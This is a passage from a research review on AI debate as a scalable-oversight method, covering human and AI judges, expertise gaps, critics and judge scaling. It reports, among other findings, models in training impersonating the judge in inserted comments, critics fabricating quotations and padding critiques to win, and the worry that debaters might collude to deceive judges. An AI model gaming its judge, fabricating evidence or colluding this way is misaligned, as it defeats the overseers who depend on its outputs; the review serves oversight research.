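The judges in both studies knew nothing about the story, but many of Michael and colleagues' judges were competitive debaters, and Khan and colleagues had selected theirs for careful reasoning. Some judges did much better than others, even though all lacked the same information. The two best judges in the study by Michael and colleagues judged a combined 36 human debates and got every one right, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. The results therefore show how well skilled judges can do without the facts, and an ordinary crowdworker might do worse.

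The choice of baseline also matters. In both studies, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a typical AI assistant gives its own best answer. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues compared oversight methods with "open consultancy", in which a person talks to an AI with no assigned side. They knew of no published test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Debate beat a consultant who was wrong half the time, but it may not beat an ordinary conversation with an accurate one.

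### Why a missing text is different from a missing skill

When a judge lacks only the text, every genuine quote narrows the gap between judge and debater. Suppose the question is why a character left the ship, and the debater quotes the line in which she explains. The judge understands that line as well as the debater does. Michael and colleagues limited the length of their debates because, in an endless debate, the debaters could reveal the whole story and close the gap.

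A missing skill is different because a judge can have all the evidence and still be unable to use it. In the chemistry case, one AI could quote Zaitsev's rule from a textbook and the other the exception for bulky bases. Both quotes would be genuine, but the lay rater couldn't tell which one applied.

Genuine quotes also helped the judges in the story experiments. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge could not tell. They suggest that other fields would need other evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. A novice may need an expert's help to interpret these. Khan and colleagues also say that their debaters and judges differed only in access to information, and that future AIs may be better than their overseers at reasoning or in other ways.

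Researchers at New York University used computer code to try to test the effect of a missing skill directly. They hired five people who could not program but had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output the program would produce. Either two AIs argued for opposite answers or a single consultant argued for one. The judge could also use a search engine. The screen showed everything needed to work out the answer, and a programmer could have followed the program line by line.

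The team ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, then dropped the project. On easy problems, GPT-4 Turbo could not argue competently for the wrong output. For harder problems, the team switched to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help whenever its instructions hinted at misleading someone. Both sides also made too many mistakes. Judges did so well with a single consultant that debate had little successful deception to correct. The researchers concluded that the AIs were too weak to test the idea and did not count the result against debate.

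The judges hardly used the search engine, visiting fewer than one website per session on average. A reader of the write-up suggested that they could have asked both AIs what to search for. That might give a novice some evidence from outside the debate, but only if the novice thinks to ask and can understand the search results.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the story experiments started without an opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges in the United States who already held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, and asked them whether particular claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant.

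Judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate and 60.0% with consultancy. In the conference version, Rahman and colleagues also report human judgements of claims about climate change, and give debate's advantage as 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects.

On the COVID-19 claims, debate improved accuracy over consultancy by 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics. The difference between these gains could be due to chance (p = 0.13), so it is only weak evidence that debate mainly helps people who already hold the correct view. The mainstream judges also had more room to improve, because they were slightly less accurate than the sceptics with a consultant. With debate, the two groups were about equally accurate.

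What people believe is a poor measure of their expertise. Someone can accept the mainstream view of vaccines because they trust their doctor, without being able to assess a clinical trial. The study adds a test of judges who start with a mistaken view. Debate seems to have helped them somewhat, though perhaps less than it helped the other judges.

### Judges who know little about the science

The most detailed evidence comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues published in October 2026. They asked members of the public about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers, planets around other stars and mirror-image molecules. They wrote 100 questions, ten on each development, and each question paired a true statement with a false one of similar length and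 detail.

The false statements were designed to appeal to people with a particular mistaken belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably think that the United States merely funded research into supersonic travel in the 1970s, then gave up. In fact, the country banned supersonic passenger flights, which restricted an existing market. Carro and colleagues first asked each participant about the general belief, then separated those who held the true belief from those who held the false one, aiming for roughly equal numbers.

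Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The debate group next read a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. The consultancy group instead questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. Afterwards, participants answered again. The researchers told them not to look anything up, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy. About 690 people took part across five experiments, and the researchers kept 507 responses after removing people who rushed or failed an attention check.

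Asking each person before and after shows who changed their mind. The table gives the results for people who judged alone. In the last group, the second question was about a different point within the same topic, to test whether people had learned something more general.

| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 to 68 |
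| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 to 66 |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 to 70 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 to 73 |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 58 to 73 |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 57 to 74 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 to 57 |

Accuracy rose by 16 points with debate but did not rise with consultancy. The increase with debate remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.028). Yet people switched answers more often after talking to a consultant (34 of 80) than after reading a debate (23 of 92).

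Debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of the people who were wrong at first (19 of 54 and 16 of 39, respectively). But among people who were right at first, debate misled only 4 of 38, while consultancy misled 18 of 41. In this experiment, the main benefit of an opponent was to stop people from abandoning a correct answer.

Other research on persuasion fits this pattern. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their view, AIs were equally persuasive whether they argued for something true or something false. If a consultant argues for each side half the time and is equally convincing on both, it will mislead about as many people as it corrects. These people may still feel better informed. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, confidence rose more with consultancy than with debate, even though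 accuracy did not rise.

### How strong is the improvement?

After the debate, only 53 of 92 judges were right, compared with an average of 46 from guessing. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from 46 about 17% of the time. We can be fairly confident that debate improved on the judges' first answers, but not that it made them better than guessing.

The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group. It finished 9 points ahead, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way. Comparing the changes in score favours debate more clearly, by 19 points with a margin of about 17, but a group that starts lower has more room to improve. We would need a larger experiment to tell how much of the gap is real.

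People with the false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, though they were still wrong more often than right. Their improvement is encouraging because the theory of debate handles mistaken judges worst. Neither belief group was large enough for its improvement to be statistically significant on its own.

This seems to contradict the study by Rahman and colleagues, in which people with mainstream beliefs gained more, but the two studies measured gains differently. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues compared the same people before and after. In the newer study, the final scores for debate and consultancy differ by 12 points for people with the true belief and 10 points for people with the false one. By that measure, the two groups benefited about equally, though the samples are too small to detect a modest difference.

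The result for related questions is also uncertain. Judges asked about a point the debate had not covered scored 58.4%, almost the same as judges asked about the point it had covered, so Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. The difference between the groups could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit may have carried over fully or largely disappeared.

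One likely reason these judges scored so much lower than the 88% that Khan and colleagues found is that they had no verified quotes. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, one AI said that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, entered commercial service in 1976. The other said that reliable supersonic flight had never been achieved, so there was nothing to ban. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this at once, but one who has never heard of it sees two confident assertions and has to guess which AI made something up.

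The judges also differed. Khan and colleagues trained theirs over several weeks and kept the best, while Carro and colleagues recruited people online who each read one short debate. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

### Confidence as a sign of who is right

Confidence also predicted accuracy here, but less well than in the story experiment. Carro and colleagues pooled the post-debate verdicts of people who judged alone and people who later discussed the debate in groups. They found that 61.3% of these verdicts were right, and 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the verdicts. In the story experiment, a threshold of 75% had given 94% accuracy and kept almost two thirds of the questions.

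A developer who trained an AI only on the confident verdicts would therefore still reward the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Whether this is good enough depends on whether those errors are random or systematic.

People who were less confident before the debate improved about 4 to 5 points more than confident people, depending on the confidence cutoff, but none of these differences was significant. Carro and colleagues treat low confidence as a rough sign of a larger gap between judge and debater, which would suggest that the least knowledgeable people gain most. But confidence is a poor measure of knowledge. In the persuasion experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A less confident judge may know less, or may be more aware of what they don't know.

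### AI judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, with mixed results. Most of these models already answered well without a debate. Five commercial models scored between 85% and 93% before seeing one, so debate could not improve their scores by much.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
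| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline for Gemma 3 4B, a small model that anyone can download, were statistically significant. The other two small models tested also became less accurate. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

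To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers then instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and that of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy hardly changed, since it rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Debate therefore seems to have slightly reinforced whichever belief the model had been given, whereas people with false beliefs had become more accurate after debate.

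The comparison with people is imperfect. The models were told to adopt a point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues note that some may have struggled to do both. A model that keeps repeating its assigned belief may be following instructions rather than holding a mistaken belief as a person would.

GPT-4o was right 86% of the time before it saw any arguments, far more often than people were after a debate, so 57.6% is a low standard for an oversight method to meet. On these questions, a developer would have got better labels by asking a weaker model than by asking the public to judge a debate between stronger ones. This would not work for questions that the weaker model cannot answer, and it would not protect against errors that the weaker and stronger models share.

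### Would experts judge debates better?

No published experiment appears to have had novices and domain experts judge the same debates in medicine, law or science. Carro and colleagues studied mostly non-experts and recorded their beliefs about each topic but not their training. Domain experts had not checked the questions, which asked for isolated facts that anyone could understand once they knew them, so the study tests a lack of knowledge more than a lack of skill.

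The closest evidence on expertise comes from debates about detective mysteries. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) found that neither self-reported expertise nor confidence was associated with higher accuracy. However, self-reports of expertise may be unreliable, and solving a detective puzzle does not require the years of training that a medical diagnosis does.

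An expert who is usually right has few errors for debate to correct, so the main danger is being talked out of a correct answer. The results for consultancy suggest that this can happen to ordinary people, and the results for debate suggest that an opponent makes it less likely. A chemist who knows why a bulky base matters should be harder to mislead than a member of the public who guessed correctly, so experts might gain less protection from debate. Debate might also help them by drawing attention to a detail they had overlooked.

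Researchers could test how well debate works for judges with different levels of subject knowledge by asking chemists, doctors and lay people the same chemistry questions before and after showing them the same debates. They would need to count wrong answers that became right separately from right answers that became wrong, because a group that made a few corrections and no new mistakes could show the same average gain as one that made many of both. The questions would also have to be hard enough for the experts to make mistakes, as those in GPQA are.

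## How does the size of the gap between judge and AI change the result?

Experiments with people are a slow way to study the expertise gap, the difference in relevant knowledge or skill between the judge and the AI. Researchers cannot choose how much chemistry a participant knows, and they have to recruit and pay new people for each comparison. Swapping in a weaker AI model takes minutes, so many studies use weak models as judges in place of less expert people, and stronger models as debaters. Their results suggest that the width of the gap is a poor guide to whether debate will work. It matters more whether the judge can check what the debaters say, and whether the debaters notice errors that the judge would miss.

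### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of this kind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The four judges were Gemma 7B, the weakest; GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which were roughly equal to each other; and Gemini Pro 1.5, which had no gap in skill with the debaters because it was the same model.

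The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three, only the debaters could read an accompanying text. In the other six, which included school mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so any gap between them was in skill or knowledge.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but Kenton and colleagues consider that an easy test, since the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether a judge does better with a debate than when answering the question alone. The table gives the results for text questions.

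| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden from judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made both the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, less accurate. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to benefit much from the arguments, while Gemini had nothing to gain from debaters that were copies of itself. If people behave similarly, a doctor might gain more from a debate about the bulky base than either a lay rater or a chemist would. But this pattern comes from only four models, all now old, and only one of the two middle judges clearly improved.

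The researchers also read 24 debates in which the strongest judge chose the wrong side. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. A better debater would not have helped much in those cases. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and half of them involved ambiguous questions.

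Kenton and colleagues also tested AIs that argued for the answer they believed. Judges tended to agree with a single consultant whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones. Because the AI was usually right, these two effects roughly cancelled out for the best judge on questions where it had the same information as the AI, and weaker judges were less accurate overall with debate. A developer who cares mainly about catching errors might still prefer debate.

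### Rating the judge and the debaters

Four judges are too few to show how accuracy changes as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared more than a dozen models, using Elo ratings like those of chess players. They treated a debate as a contest that the judge wins by picking the right side. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' rating is D, the judge's chance of winning is

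p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

A judge with the same rating as the debaters wins 50% of the time, one rated 100 points above them wins 64%, and one rated 400 points above wins 91%.

These ratings measure only skill at debate. For general ability, g, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill in a role to stay flat until g reaches a minimum, g₁, then rise by α points for each extra point of g, and level off at a higher point, g₂. A judge below g₁ cannot follow the debate at all, and a judge above g₂ already does as well as anyone could.

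On questions about common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability, but debaters' ratings hardly changed. This makes sense if the same model plays both sides, because a more capable liar also faces a more capable opponent. The pattern was similar for QuALITY's long stories and for logic puzzles. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, judges' ratings were also mostly flat.

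If debaters' ratings really do stay flat as their general ability rises, the effect of a gap depends on how it arises. As a hypothetical example, suppose that α is 0.5 and a judge is rated 300 points above the debaters, which gives the judge an 85% chance of picking the right side. Making the debaters 400 points stronger in general ability leaves that chance at 85%. Making the judge 400 points weaker in general ability lowers the judge's rating by 200 points and the chance to 64%. By this reasoning, progress in AI would not by itself make debate fail for a lay rater, but the lay rater would keep doing worse than the chemist.

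That is an optimistic reading of limited data. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each collection, and the general ratings of all their models were within 274 points of each other. They also assumed that the debaters would genuinely oppose each other, but advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Their own forecast is less encouraging. They considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that the best such chain using debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. They expected that figure to approach 50%, the success rate of a judge who picks sides at random, as the gap widened.

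### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what determines whether debate helps a weak judge. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

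The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Computers can check both kinds of solution, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

The table shows how much the critic changed judges' macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it never identifies an incorrect solution. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done some checking of its own.

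| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solved alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
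| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no measurable effect in the last two. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain this, since the gap was about 9 points both for the two larger Qwen models, where the critic helped a lot, and for the gpt-oss models, where it had no measurable effect.

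Elasky and colleagues found that whenever the critic helped, it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tested the critic's points instead of merely summarising them. In the two failed pairings, the critic was better than the judge at solving the problems but no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also checked less once they had a critic.

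*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one case of each kind. In a programming problem, the program had to arrange n points into a tree (a branching diagram of connected points) so that the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic took part, it pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing example with three points and a required total of 3, where the minimum is 5. The judge worked through the example and rejected the program.

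In one case from the gpt-oss pairing, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero that the program did not contain. It dismissed the critic's decisive objection and got the answer wrong.

Where critics helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected barely changed. The drop is useful for training because approving a wrong solution teaches the AI to repeat it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. Removing the later rebuttals in these pairings left 94% to 99% of verdicts the same.

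The size of the benefit depends partly on the judge's instructions. When the researchers simplified them for the two larger Qwen models, the judge's unaided performance improved, and the critic's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The five pairings also cannot show which condition matters more, because each pairing met both or neither. The three successful pairings were the most capable, so general ability might explain both conditions.

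### Giving a weak judge less to decide

If a judge cannot assess the arguments, the debaters could try to settle the question themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AIs look for the point their disagreement depended on and let either of them change its answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, including GPQA, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% with ordinary debate.

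The method also reduces the judge's role. Jiang and colleagues show mathematically that when the two AIs usually agree, the judge's ability has little effect on the result, because the judge nearly always accepts what they agree on, even when it is wrong. The researchers assume that the AIs are trying to find the truth. Under that assumption, a lay rater might do almost as well as a chemist, but neither would provide much of a check.

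### What happens when the AI trains against the judge

A judge that does well against finished models may do worse once an AI has spent thousands of attempts learning what the judge approves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, reports an experiment on this problem. RLAIF works like RLHF, but an AI judge, rather than a person, gives the approval. Reward hacking, which includes judge hacking, means gaining reward without doing the task better.

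The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. In one version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, another copy of the model criticised the solution, and this critic's reward rose whenever the first copy's reward fell.

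Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy the model lost by learning from a judge. After the peak, accuracy stayed close to its highest level with a critic but fell without one, even as the judge's approval kept rising. This difference matters more than the gap in peak accuracy, because developers who have no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

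Without a critic, the model used crude tricks. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and it was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Over the same run, the judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The model learned to fool this judge much faster. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting the model answer the critic raised accuracy further, almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic. The extra round had not helped the normal judge. Weak judges may therefore need longer debates than strong ones, at least during training.

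Critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, causing accuracy to collapse. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it may also have stopped critics from explaining subtle errors. With the weakened judge, critics often made up quotations from the solution they were criticising. The researchers also used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. This critic learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

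### Is it the judge or the gap?

The weakened judge was both less capable in absolute terms and further behind the model being trained, so this experiment cannot show which of the two made it easier to fool. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by training two small models on school mathematics problems and pairing them with eight judges in 12 combinations. In most of these, the judge was larger than the model being trained, so a bigger gap meant the judge was further ahead.

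In a comparison that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger lead over the AI came to accept wrong answers sooner, the opposite of what should happen if the size of the gap determined how quickly this occurs. A judge with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) had a larger lead over a 0.5-billion model than a 7-billion judge had over a 1.5-billion model. After about 26 training steps, the 3-billion judge was accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. The 7-billion judge reached that point after about 90 steps.

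Wang also measured how well each judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training began. Judges that were better at this later accepted fewer wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the size of the gap and wrong answers accepted was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not rule out that the gap mattered as much as the judge's ability.

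Even the best judge made simple mistakes. It approved a solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Across all 12 combinations, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, although judges approved more and more answers. The larger model gained 5.4 points when the reward was based on correct answers instead of a judge's approval.

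These results agree with the flat debater ratings that Engels and colleagues found, since both suggest that the judge's own ability matters more than its distance from the AI. But scalable oversight is mainly about judges weaker than the AI, and Wang tested only one judge smaller than the model being trained. Results with that judge showed no sign of a gap effect, but it was only slightly weaker than the model, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the model's 61%.

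### Can a weak model stand in for a novice?

A weak model tends to be worse at everything, including knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, while people's abilities are more uneven. The lay rater in the chemistry case may reason as well as the chemist, and the doctor is an expert in another subject. Replacing a large model with a small one therefore poorly imitates replacing the chemist with the lay rater or the doctor. Google DeepMind's weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and 50 words to reply, resembles a hurried rater more than an ignorant one.

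AI judges also have more in common with AI debaters than human judges do. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, and in Google DeepMind's training experiment, the same company made both models, probably using much of the same training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they shared a developer or underlying design, or if they were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as their abilities improve. An AI judge might therefore miss an error that a person would notice. It might also follow an argument that would baffle a person, because it has learned to reason in a similar way to the debater.

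We can't easily predict which effect will be larger. Wang trained models from the Qwen family, and the Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters approved fewer of their new errors than judges of similar size from two other families. Shared blind spots would suggest the opposite, but the Qwen judge was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start.

The most direct check is to show the same debates to people and models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did this and found that only the people corrected their judgments. Kenton and colleagues suggest that such differences may arise because developers mostly train models to answer questions and seldom to judge debates. If so, a little training in judging could make AI judges much better without making them any more like novices.

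For some purposes, it may not matter whether a weaker AI judge resembles a human one. Google DeepMind's researchers expect companies to use current AIs to judge the next generation during training, partly because a single attempt at a task can be millions of tokens (pieces of text) long, far too much for a person to read. The weaker model would then be the actual overseer rather than a stand-in for a person. People would design the debate rules and audit the results, but an auditor without subject knowledge could still miss an error that both AIs had made.

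## Can critiques or conversation with an AI let a non-expert judge like an expert?

One simple way to help a judge is to let them question an AI for as long as they like. An early trial suggested that this could take non-experts more than halfway to expert accuracy, but they may have made much of that gain by accepting the AI's answers without checking them. There is stronger evidence that critiques help people find faults they would otherwise miss, though critiques do less for someone who can't tell whether a claimed fault is real.

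### Questioning a model

In the 2022 trial, Bowman and colleagues gave two groups of people four-option multiple-choice questions. One group answered questions from MMLU, which draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other answered QuALITY questions about long stories, with five minutes for each question. Both groups could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

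| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people closed 55% of the gap between their own score and the expert estimate on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. They also outscored the model at its best. But their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, which was more than their accuracy justified. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers, weighted by confidence, the combined confidence was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, on 84 of the exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

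Participants described several ways of catching the model's mistakes. Some asked for individual facts before asking for an opinion, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early on. Others presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation each time to see whether the model stayed consistent. Participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic. They also saw the correct answer after every question, and this feedback, which a real overseer would not have, showed them which tactics worked.

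### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer conversations about the exam questions tended to precede worse answers, whereas we might expect better ones if these tactics explained the improvement. People sent an average of 4.52 messages before a right answer and 5.60 before a wrong one (p = 0.013), and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

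Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have followed a simple rule of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. The transcripts don't prove this. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so questioning the model may still have helped. But the rule could produce a large gain even if people never checked the model's answers.

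Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 questions and guesses the other 57. With four options, about 14 of the guesses will be right, for a total of 57. The model also gets 57 right, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the questions the person knows and doesn't know. If the person answers the 43 and copies the model on the rest, about 33 of the copied answers will be right, for a total of 76. This is almost exactly what people scored with the model in the trial. The match is partly luck, since real people don't know exactly which of their answers are right, and the model did better when it reasoned step by step.

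The person improves on the model only on questions where the person knows the answer and the model gets it wrong. Such questions become rarer as models improve, and they disappear once the model knows everything the person knows. The table shows both cases for the same person.

| Model alone | Score with the rule, if the model's mistakes are spread evenly | Score with the rule, if the model knows everything the person knows |
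|---|---|---|
| 57% | 76% | 57% |
| 75% | 86% | 75% |
| 95% | 97% | 95% |

The rule can also do harm if people are wrong about what they know. Suppose five of the 43 answers are wrong because they come from half-remembered rules, like the doctor's version of Zaitsev's rule. With the weakest model and evenly spread mistakes, the person would still score about 71%, well above the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the person would lower the score to 92%. So a near-expert who usefully checked an older model could make a newer model's answers worse.

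On the story questions, conversation length was not linked to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues point out that the rule would have been little use there, because people had no time to read the story and so seldom knew the answer. Instead, some participants asked the model for a quotation and looked it up. They could check the model's answers this way only because the evidence was in front of them and in plain English.

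### Questions that people could not answer alone

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer from memory. In the first, which their extended version describes most fully, 192 members of the public each answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an artificial language. When the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and they received tips based on the tactics from the 2022 trial. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began.

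People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model. Afterwards, they were right 69% of the time if they had not seen the arguments and 73% if they had. Anyone who always accepted the model's original answers would have scored 75%.

Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, and people answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly. Judging from the overall scores, they also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, so using their own judgement lost them more correct answers than it gained.

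The researchers read the 72 conversations to see how people had avoided the model's mistakes. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. The other 12 involved slips, prior knowledge or no useful information from the model. People therefore exposed about one in five of the model's errors through skilful questioning. Recchia and colleagues note that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

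Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it helped on questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001). Participants who read both arguments were also less inclined to move towards the model's answer. The researchers had not planned this comparison of accuracy in advance, so it needs repeating. The result fits the evidence from debate that hearing the other side protects people from a persuasive but mistaken adviser.

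The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

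The suggestions made no significant difference. People scored 73% with them and 74% without them. Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. But someone who doesn't know the subject may not know where to look for a contradiction. Specialists who examined the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

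Ten more people did the research without AI help. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost everyone. Ten people are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but showing the AI's answer may have moved both weak and strong researchers towards the AI's own score, which would help the weakest judges but hurt the best ones.

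### What a critic adds

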